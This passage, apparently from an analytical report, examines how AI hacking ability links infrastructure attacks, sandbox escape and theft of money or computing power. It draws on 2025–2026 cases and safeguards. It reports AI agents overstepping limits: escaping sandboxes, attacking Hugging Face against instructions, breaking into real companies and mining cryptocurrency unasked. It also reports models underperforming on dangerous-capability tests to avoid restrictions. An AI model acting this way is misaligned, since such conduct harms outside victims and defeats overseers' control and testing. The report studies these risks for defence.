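Ordinary botnets can recover from a shutdown. In January 2021 police forces from several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, one of the largest botnets of its time. It was back by November because some of its operators were still free. In a self-sustaining network, every surviving copy could rebuild the network as those operators did. If defenders removed 99% of a network of 1,000 copies and R stayed at 2, the remaining ten would need only about seven rounds to restore it. Defenders would have to keep R below 1 for as long as any copies were left, for example by monitoring large blocks of GPUs. There is no evidence yet of how well they would do, since the July agents ran on hardware that OpenAI could switch off.

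Patching lowers r, because each repaired flaw closes a way into new machines, but it works slowly. The WannaCry worm infected computers around the world in May 2017 through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for the US government to help decide which flaws to fix first. It also urges every company that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, but many small utilities and hospitals will not manage that.

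To last, a network of hacked machines has to find new flaws faster than its victims fix the old ones. The July agents found at least five previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, which is good evidence of speed, but all five were in the systems of two companies. Phones, routers, banks and power stations run quite different software, and an exploit for one usually doesn't work on the others. Dhamani makes this point about disparate networks. It is a much stronger reason to doubt that a network could spread to "the entire internet" than to doubt that it could become a very large botnet.

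An AI network would also have rivals. Sabin reports that in September 2026 Google and Anthropic described several new cases of states and criminals automating their attacks with swarms of agents. These attackers would look for the same vulnerable machines and badly written contracts as the AI network. Mirai, a 2016 botnet, removed competing malware from the devices it captured, and AI agents could do the same. Clumsy rivals would also draw attention to flaws and get them fixed. This should slow the growth of any one network, but several competing botnets may do as much damage as one.

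### From computers to institutions

The damage in Amodei's forecast does not require a self-sustaining network. Rahul Madduluri, whose company Doppel sells protection against online deception, told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released through an update to Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, is a precedent. It spread far beyond Ukraine and caused damage commonly estimated at about $10 billion. AI agents have begun to target similar systems. Franzen cites a Reuters report that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a widely used store of software packages, and that researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages.

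Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be at least 20 times the cost of NotPetya. A swarm might cause that much by disabling many companies at once for a week or two, and it could do so from its developer's servers before anyone stopped it. Such an attack seems much more likely than a network of hacked machines that sustains itself for years.

Using hacked computers to rule people or institutions is harder still. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, disrupted about a tenth of the computers then on the internet, but it gave him no power over the universities and military sites that owned them. An intruder that controls a ministry's computers can read its mail, stop its payments and forge its orders. But officials can telephone one another, go back to paper and disconnect the machines, and an order has no effect if people refuse to carry it out.

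In an example from Dubber and Lazar, a military agent reads in stolen documents that an electoral commission prints its voter rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the registration data and the backups the day before printing. This may well ruin the election, but it does not make the agent the winner or let it govern the country.

An AI that hacked an institution's computers would have much more influence over it if the staff could no longer work without those computers or check their output. If an AI system writes a ministry's assessments, drafts its decisions and monitors its own security, officials may carry out its wishes without knowing it. Cotra's later steps require governments and armies to have become this dependent. That would happen through handing over their work, and hacking skill has little influence on whether they do so.

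## Restricted releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: which safeguard stops which danger

A network of agents on hacked machines would need a model that is very good at hacking, and developers have some control over who can use such a model. Because of this skill, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders, and in September OpenAI reserved the full hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. Both decisions limit what customers can do, but such limits would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents belonged to the developer itself.

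### Claude Mythos Preview and its selected users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with a programme for defenders in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason. If that is right, any model that becomes good enough at programming will also be good at hacking, even if its developer didn't intend it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It held Mythos Preview back because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and to give defenders time to fix flaws before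 attackers had an equivalent model.

The first users of Claude Mythos Preview were 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free usage. *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, reports that classifiers monitored these users for misuse but did not block them. Protection against misuse therefore depended mainly on which users Anthropic chose.

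In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies. It later released Claude Fable 5 to the public but blocked dual-use cyber work, which could help attackers as well as defenders. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described an option between these two. A customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and list flaws and suggested repairs, but can't give the model other instructions. This suits a small company that wants its software fixed and doesn't need exploits.

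Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered three tiers of direct access under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
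| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on power grids or transfers between banks | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access. Most utilities need only the defensive tier, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access. Anthropic bans physical damage, extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier.

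These checks should keep out most strangers with bad intentions. They do less against an intruder who steals an approved user's credentials, which are now worth stealing. Anthropic evidently expects such theft, since it requires users to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will no longer accept long-lived keys, even in the lowest tier.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the newest model in the programme. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model is better at discovering flaws and less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. These results come only from the developer, and a model that rarely tries to escape may still be able to.

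### GPT-6 Astra, the first model at the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking skill in Astra, which was still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's precautions, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the weights. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

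A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. But Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, so the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". The difference matters because whether a model counts as Critical depends on the definition.

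OpenAI first gave full access to a small group of "alpha testers" and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore has a commercial reason to widen access and a reason to look careful while doing so.

Everyone else gets a version with more restrictions. In tests with jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a determined user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

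1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

In practice, the attempts would not be independent. OpenAI also has classifiers and checks that follow suspicious accounts across conversations, so a user who fails nine times should have attracted attention by the tenth attempt. The calculation still shows why refusals alone would not be enough.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what other OpenAI agents had done in July. It added tempting targets to the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, Astra was likely to score well because OpenAI had designed the test after a famous failure and trained Astra to respect such limits. In other simulations, Astra did attack targets outside its task. OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

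### How the rules classify hacking

OpenAI rated Astra under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Decoder explains that the framework has "tracked" categories for known dangers with established safety procedures, and "research" categories for less well understood ones. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-copying is a research category, so a model can reach the highest level for hacking without a formal rating of its ability to copy itself.

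The cyber category nevertheless covers more than misuse. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model itself, both inside and outside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 critique, expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones. Cyber was the only category that triggered one set of safeguards, apparently those against misalignment, so a cyber threshold that was too high would delay protection against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so these rules may soon change.

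In a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI puts cyber offence and loss of control in separate tiers, alongside harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The same four systemic risks appear in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, an attack on a water supply belongs to cyber offence, while self-replication and power-seeking by a model belong to loss of control. The robbery of an exchange would therefore come under a different heading depending on whether a thief used a model to commit it or the model did it for itself, though the intrusion might be identical.

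The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly groups hacking with other kinds of misuse and deals separately with models that could reason their way around human control. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking, but they listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and mentioned tiered access as a possible response. Anthropic then announced the restrictions on Mythos Preview without citing any threshold in that policy, so a developer can evidently limit a model for its hacking skill before its own rules require it to.

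Malicious customers and misaligned models call for different tests, so it makes sense to assess their dispositions under separate headings. It makes less sense to separate the evidence about hacking ability. When Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, the result was evidence about both what a criminal could do with the model and what it might take to contain it. The people who assess each risk need to see the same result, but before the July attack OpenAI's teams failed to put together what they knew.

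### Five safeguards and three dangers

The table gives the effect of each safeguard when it works as intended.

| Safeguard | Attack on infrastructure | Containment escape | Theft of money or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers on a public product | Block many malicious users | No effect on internal tests that run without them | Block many break-ins, but less of the laundering |
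| Restricted access | Reduces the number of possible attackers for a while | Almost no effect, because the developer always has access | Reduces the number of possible thieves for a while |
| Sandboxing and network isolation | Stop attacks by models in training or tests, but not by customers | The main barrier | Stop theft from outsiders, but not misuse of the developer's own hardware |
| Weight security | Keeps attackers from getting an unguarded copy | Stops self-copying, but not an escape onto the internet | Keeps thieves from getting an unguarded copy |
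| Patching of outside software | Closes some ways in, often slowly | Closes some ways out of a sandbox | Closes some ways in, but does little against deception |

Cyber classifiers can stop a customer who wants to attack a waterworks or a bank, but they are far from perfect. The attacker at Monterrey and the espionage group both used commercial versions of Claude. Classifiers can also block attempts to write an exploit for theft, but moving coins between thousands of addresses doesn't look much like hacking. ROME also didn't need to break into the servers on which it reportedly mined cryptocurrency.

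Classifiers had no effect on the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had switched them off for the test. Anthropic's test runs at Irregular and AISI's test in July also ran without classifiers. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But even a company with excellent classifiers on its public models can lack that protection in the tests where its newest models try hardest to hack something.

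A classifier can be useful in a test without blocking anything. OpenAI ran its ExploitGym trap test with the safeguards in observation-only mode, and Anthropic reportedly did the same for its Glasswing partners. If the classifier only alerts a person, testers can still see the model's full ability, and someone can stop the model when it attacks a real company. But the person has to act on the alert, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after receiving one.

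Until others have a comparable model, restricted access reduces the number of people who could direct the best models at a power grid or an exchange. It can't prevent an escape during the developer's own tests. Outside testers also need versions with fewer blocks, and one of the models in AISI's test, Mythos 5, tried to trick real programmers into accepting malicious code.

Sandboxing and network isolation matter most before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company trains its most advanced models inside sandboxes on virtual machines, in clusters cut off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If these barriers hold, they prevent escape and everything that would follow from it, including theft from other companies and attacks on their systems. But they would not stop a model from using its developer's own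 GPUs for something else.

Isolation also slows research. After the July attack, OpenAI paused research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use internet tools, and then checked each type of work before allowing it again. Isolation also has to loosen once a model has customers, because an agent that can't reach anything is of little use to them. If a customer gives an agent access to a pump station, for example, the developer's sandbox no longer protects the pumps. At that stage OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the system around it.

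Weight security protects against outsiders running the model without classifiers, which helps against all three dangers. It also prevents a model from copying itself elsewhere, if the security is close to the higher levels RAND defined. It does not prevent the milder form of escape, which was all the July agents needed to attack Hugging Face.

### Patching as a common remedy

Of the five safeguards, only patching still helps when a criminal runs an open-weight model, because it protects the target regardless of who is attacking. Repairing a flaw in an office network closes a route to the pumps, the bank account and the servers. Patching can also strengthen a sandbox. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw to take over the machine running OpenAI's package service, and an ordinary update might have stopped them at that point.

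Much of what the intruders did, though, did not depend on unpatched software. The attacker at Monterrey was guessing a password, and the models at Irregular got most of what they took through weak passwords and exposed credentials. At Bybit, the thieves deceived the staff. The owners of a cryptocurrency smart contract often can't change its code after publishing it, so they have to move the money before a thief does.

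Where patching does help, it has not kept up with discovery. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and that they had patched 75. It said such flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases.

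The position in the autumn was worse. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Two months later the total was 217. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the figures for 2 November:

- Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had entered 7,349 of them in the ledger.
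- Of those, 5,276 were real and distinct. The rest were duplicates or withdrawn.
- Anthropic had reported 4,866 that were still unfixed, and had yet to report 193.
- The remaining 217 had been fixed, about 4% of all those reported.

The maintainers fixed about seven flaws a week from April to November. At that rate, they would need about 13 years to fix the flaws already reported.

The true repair rate is probably higher. Anthropic warned in May that it was likely to miss some repairs, because maintainers don't always announce them. It also said that most reports were then less than 90 days old, the usual period before a finder publishes a flaw. By November, that could no longer explain the delay for anything reported before August. Anthropic added that maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had too much to do, and that some had asked it to slow down.

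Anthropic now sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves those maintainers with more of the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, but Garrity questions how that figure accounts for duplicates and withdrawals. Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but doing so prevents outsiders from checking most of the claims.

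Companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's scanning service patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model for this work. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of partners and covers different software from the ledger, so the ledger's 217 fixes can't show how many of the partners' flaws remain unfixed.

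### From a published fix to a safer pump station

A fix protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. Microsoft's September batch fixed nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, about ten times the usual monthly number, and its October batch fixed more than 1,400. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the company credits AI for October's volume. Staff at each customer have to test and then install these updates.

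Even professional distributors can be slow to pass on fixes. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, fixed a serious flaw in mid-October. Another edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that two major distributions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. By then the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had seen what looked like people searching the internet for vulnerable servers. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because they can use it to find the flaw.

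Ordinary organisations take even longer. The rating agency Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Verizon's 2026 data breach report, cited by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that the US government lists as under attack.

A water utility has further reasons to wait. At Tarn, staff would have to stop a pump or run it by hand while they updated its controller, and they would want the supplier's assurance that the pump would start again. The supplier may no longer exist. Perhaps two of Tarn's 200 staff understand the pumps, so the utility could reasonably decide each month that a failed update is a greater danger than waiting.

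Partial patching also gives uneven protection. Suppose Tarn's network has 20 flaws, any one of which would let a capable intruder in, and Tarn has a 90% chance of fixing each one in time. The chance that it fixes all of them is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per flaw, it is about 82%. But if an intruder needs three particular flaws in sequence and has no substitutes, even a 50% chance of fixing each one leaves the route open only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Patching is therefore most useful where there are already several barriers, which is more true of a well-designed sandbox than of most small utilities.

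Tarn can reduce its risk by choosing which flaws to fix first. By October 2026, Microsoft had disclosed more than 4,000 vulnerabilities that year, but the government had added only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws, a number a small utility could manage. However, the list reflects only what attackers have found worth exploiting so far, and AI is reducing the effort needed to exploit the rest.

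### Training models to hack for defence

In mid-October OpenAI used an unreleased cybersecurity model to search the Linux kernel for flaws. Hackaday reports that the model found 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and wrote 948 working exploits, each of which turned limited access to a machine into full control. The search cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per exploit, while a well-known hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for an exploit of this kind.

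The argument for training models to hack is that attackers will soon have the same ability, so defenders should find the flaws first. Working exploits also help a maintainer who receives 45 reports, who can ignore those whose exploits don't work and start with the flaws that have been shown to let an intruder take over the machine. If Anthropic is right that hacking skill comes with programming skill, a developer that refused to train its models to hack would still end up with models that could.

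The objection is that attackers can use a discovery immediately, while defenders benefit only after developers fix the software and users install the fix. A collection of unfixed flaws is also dangerous because anyone who stole OpenAI's or Anthropic's would have hundreds or thousands of ways into other people's computers. The kind of flaw OpenAI looked for is a particular concern, because a model inside a sandbox needs the same kind to take over the machine running the sandbox.

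During the ten days the search ran, other people patched more than 100 kernel flaws of the same kind and publicly discussed about 300 more. So some of the flaws it found would have come to light anyway, and attackers may well have found others. This is a reason to keep searching, but it doesn't settle how much a developer should train a model specifically to write exploits.

The case for such training seems strong where whoever finds a flaw can also fix it, as at Mozilla, and much weaker for software whose maintainers are already months behind. More reports would do little for those maintainers, but money or finished patches might help. Anthropic has started to fund some of this work with $35 million in usage credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI says it is submitting patches for the kernel flaws along with its reports, starting with the most critical.

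A strong sandbox is still needed, because a model learning to write exploits has to practise somewhere without refusals or classifiers stopping it. The agents in July were in the same situation.

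## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether the dangers can be separated

A model that learns hacking to defend software has a skill that a saboteur, an escaping agent or a thief could also use. The cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much else each would need.

| Case | Intrusion skills used | What else it needed | Who or what set the aim | Where it stopped, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
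| Espionage campaign (2025) | Exploring networks, collecting credentials, lateral movement | People to approve key decisions and check results | The operators | Took information and attempted no sabotage |
| Monterrey water utility | The same, plus writing tools | A way past the gateway, then knowledge of the waterworks | A person, though Claude proposed the water controls | At a login page, because Claude could not guess the password |
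| Cooling Tower range | Office intrusion, then industrial controls | A network without defenders | The testers | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, where the simulation ended |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Zero-days, exposed credentials, privilege escalation, lateral movement | A package service with internet access, and a message board | The agents, against their instructions | Many agents stopped at once for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face revoked credentials |
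| Claude in Irregular's tests | Weak passwords, exposed credentials, a malicious package | An internet connection open by mistake | The testers ordered an attack, and Claude hit real companies | One model stopped itself, but two of the three victims had noticed nothing |
| AISI's July test | Tampering with public software, using another agent's credential | Internet access, invented identities | The testers set the exercise, and the agents chose outsiders | A maintainer refused the code, and staff ended the runs |
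| Trajectory Labs' agents | Searching for credentials, impersonating staff | A public website | The testers set an impossible task, and the agents chose intrusion | Epoch AI's defences held |
| Palisade's self-copying test | A web flaw, a credential, full control of a server | Downloadable weights, a suitable server | The testers | Often at the transfer of the weights |
| Smart-contract tests | Finding and exploiting flaws in code | Money to pay for searches and sometimes to fund the attack | The researchers | In simulation, before any laundering |
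| South Korean banks | Entry through peripheral systems | Unknown | Unknown | At customer data, for unknown reasons |
| ROME | Hardly any | Servers it already had | Nobody asked for it, and its motive is uncertain | Firewall alerts led the developers to restrict it |

People found most of these cases while testing for hacking or investigating a break-in, so naturally the cases involve a lot of hacking. They are good evidence of how far hacking can take an AI system towards causing catastrophic harm, escaping containment or acquiring power, but very poor evidence that hacking is the only way to do these things.

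### Breaking in and finishing the job

Agents or their operators used or searched for credentials in seven of the eleven cases. The same early stages also recurred across cases. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* lists the work that AI supported at Monterrey as reconnaissance, tool development, credential attacks and lateral movement. The same list would describe most of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, though the Monterrey intruder was after government records and OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a test.

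The two clearest exceptions are ways of gaining money or computing power. A thief who exploits a smart contract needs to find a flaw but doesn't have to move through an office network, and ROME was already on the servers it reportedly used for mining. Power acquisition therefore seems to depend less on the full sequence of an intrusion than catastrophic harm or containment escape does.

The last steps have much less in common. Knowing how fast Tarn's tank drains doesn't help someone hide stolen ether, and neither skill helps with copying a terabyte out of a datacentre.

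These are different abilities, but a general-purpose model may gain several of them at once. Measuring how closely test scores for these abilities move together can partly show whether it does.

### What correlated scores can show

Epoch AI compared how models rank on more than a dozen general benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means they put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model that does well at mathematics usually does well at programming too, but a correlation of 0.73 still leaves nearly half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other (1 − 0.73² ≈ 0.47).

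None of Epoch AI's categories was cybersecurity, but other work suggests that hacking skill also rises with general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between general reasoning and success at CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. The models it tested consistently failed at exercises that needed long-range planning, but newer models are much less limited in this way. AISI has suggested that offensive skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). This would explain why two companies' models reached similar scores on AISI's expert-level tasks within weeks of each other, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5.

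An older paper, *Safetywashing* (2024), examined WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and found that scores closely tracked general capability in all three fields. The reported correlation for biology is negative (−87.5%) because *Safetywashing* inverts the scoring so that a higher score means less dangerous knowledge. Answering questions is also very different from carrying out an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this warning about the chemistry questions, on which the models it compares score between 58.6% and 78.2%.

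The most important reason not to read too much into such figures is that models improve over time. Epoch AI warns that scores on a test given to models from many different years will correlate with scores on almost any other such test, because old models do badly at everything and new ones do well. Children's shoe sizes similarly correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Comparing models of about the same age and size would better show whether two abilities are linked.

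Model rankings also depend on the scoring method. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used a standard procedure to rescore 10 models' answers to several cybersecurity benchmarks, and the order of the models changed substantially on some benchmarks. If the rankings are unreliable, any correlation based on them is unreliable too.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model can write exploits. The benchmarks include the thefts in SCONE-bench and AISI's cyber ranges, but none measures laundering or the transfer of stolen weights. An index like this mostly measures breaking in, so it can't show whether those last steps improve at the same pace.

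Palisade's experiment is more useful here because Palisade scored breaking in and starting a copy separately. Across the seven models in its main comparison, the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.07. Claude Opus 4 tied for first at breaking in but was second to last at starting a copy. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. The targets were also too easy to separate the strongest models at breaking in. Still, a high correlation among hacking tests evidently doesn't guarantee a high correlation between hacking and the steps that follow it.

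Even hacking may be more than one skill. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The jump was clear for exploiting known flaws but not for finding new ones, because earlier models were already good at finding them. In cURL's heavily checked code, Mythos Preview's first search turned up one minor flaw and four false alarms.

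This index can show that a model has suddenly jumped ahead, but not whether hacking improves faster than everything else in the long run. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

Correlations between models' abilities also don't predict how models will use them. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models use dangerous capabilities, including hacking and self-copying, and found that this was largely unrelated to their general ability. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's high hacking score whether it is more or less likely to attack somebody.

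The claim that the dangers are separable in skill therefore looks false for breaking in. It is true of some models for the last steps, but perhaps not for long. Over nine months, Claude went from rarely starting a copy to usually doing so. A model first completed an industrial range about a month after AISI reported the first completion of an office range. Models may take longer to master laundering or learn the details of a particular site, but nobody has measured either well enough to say.

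### Whether an escape would come first

An escape would be a useful warning if models could leave a sandbox well before they could do large-scale harm outside it. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet on 8 July, three days before they were inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. An earlier sign came on 8 May, 64 days before the break-in, when an agent first tried to get online through the package service. Others succeeded on 26 May. Two months is enough time for a laboratory to respond if it understands what it is seeing, but too little for a water utility to do so.

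Misuse can happen without an escape to warn of it, because a customer's agent is not confined. The attacker at Monterrey was trying passwords on a water utility's gateway six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Claude also broke into real companies during Irregular's tests without escaping from anything.

Small versions of the three dangers appeared close together. Between October 2025 and July 2026, models found a tiny profit in smart contracts, reached the edge of a real utility's controls, completed a simulated attack on an industrial system and escaped from a sandbox. Those nine months include the time people took to set up and publish the tests.

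The order also says little about difficulty, because it depends so much on where the agents were. Suppose that an agent escapes from a sandbox in 1 of 10,000 runs, and that an agent placed in a utility's office network reaches the pumps in 1 of 100. A developer that launches 50,000 agents in sandboxes can expect about five escapes. If only ten agents ever run at utilities, the chance that any of them reaches the pumps is

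1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or just under 10%. The escape would very probably happen first, although it is a hundred times less likely in any one run.

The real situation in July was lopsided in the same way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a sandbox, and nobody has reported running nearly that many inside a power company. If developers had tested their agents inside one instead, the first famous incident might have been a blackout.

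None of this settles whether small escapes will come long before large-scale harm. There could still be years between an agent that gets onto the internet and one that can wreck a power grid or sustain itself on hacked machines, since both require much more than breaking in. But forecasts of that interval have a poor record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, noted that AI systems could not yet execute cyberattacks autonomously and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. That may well have been accurate when it was written, but the attack on Hugging Face came five months after publication, which shows how quickly such an assessment can go out of date.

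A test may also fail to give warning because the model recognises it. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. If a model did this on a test of self-copying, the first sign of the ability might come outside the laboratory.

There is little evidence that the dangers can be separated in time. The small versions came too close together to give most people useful warning, and the large versions have not happened.

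### Separate headings and shared flaws

Two well-known classifications of AI risks treat hacking and loss of control separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six risks along seven dimensions, such as who acts and whether they intend harm. In this classification, "cyber offense" is intentional, and either people or AI systems may carry it out. An AI system always causes "sudden loss of control", and the harm may or may not be intended.

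The attack on Hugging Face fits neither heading very well. For intentional harm, Chin recommends measures such as checking customers' identities and detecting malicious use, but the attackers in July were OpenAI's own agents. The account of sudden loss of control starts with a superintelligent AI and ends with human extinction, so it is of little help with agents that were trying to pass a test. Both headings also assume a single agent, whereas about 1,200 agents used the message board.

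The two headings also have identical entries in the remaining four dimensions, so the risks look quite similar in Chin's own table. Chin lists better cybersecurity as a remedy for intentional harm, but a patched server is just as hard to enter for an AI system acting by itself. Chin acknowledges that real risks are much more entangled than analyzing each one separately suggests.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar division, with cyberattacks under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". But their chapter on loss of control refers back to the one on cyberattacks, because an AI system could use hacking to stop people from regaining control of it. They also name three conditions for losing control: the AI system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it can do damage. These conditions are a better starting point for all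 three dangers than the two headings. The dangers share much of the same capability. The tendency to use it harmfully has to be studied separately in customers and in models, and where the system is deployed largely determines whether the victim is a town, a developer or a bank.

There are good practical reasons to treat the dangers separately. Vetting customers doesn't protect against a model that is still in training, and improving one model's behaviour does little to stop a criminal who has downloaded a different one. The relevant experts also work in different places. A waterworks engineer knows what happens when a pump runs dry, and a cryptocurrency exchange's compliance staff know which addresses to freeze. Putting both under a single "AI hacking" department would probably waste their expertise.

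The argument for treating the dangers together is that all the victims share software. Epoch AI calculated that 21 notable organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline, though some of the rise may reflect higher spending on searching for them. A developer that assesses misuse in one team and containment in another may not notice that both rely on the same unpatched program.

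*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between two failures that have a common cause and two failures where one leads to the other. If a criminal robs an exchange and a model leaves its sandbox by exploiting the same flaw, the flaw is a common cause, and repairing it prevents both. When the July agents got onto the internet and then robbed Hugging Face, the first failure led to the second, and someone could have stopped the sequence at several points, including after the escape.

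There is little evidence that a measure aimed at only one of the dangers can stop that danger. The attempts at Monterrey and Epoch AI failed at ordinary barriers to intrusion. Hugging Face revoked credentials, Alibaba's team responded to a firewall alert, and people intervened in AISI's test. No real attack by AI reached a hand-operated valve, a limit on outgoing weights or a second signature on a payment. The separate systems at the Korean banks may have protected the money, but nobody has reported whether the intruder tried to take any.

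Attacks by people provide some of the missing evidence, and it is mixed. In Ukraine, crews restored power within hours by closing circuit breakers by hand, which would be useless against theft. After the Bybit robbery, freezing stolen coins recovered less than 5% of the money in three months. Separate control seems possible in principle, but works much better for some goals than for others. Separate control is largely untested for AI systems, so it would be rash to weaken the shared barriers in the hope that the later ones will hold.

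### One root and three ends

A shared skill changes the chance that the dangers occur together, even if it doesn't change how likely each one is. Suppose that attacks on infrastructure, containment escape and power acquisition each have a probability of 0.3 over some period. If they are independent, the chance that all three occur is

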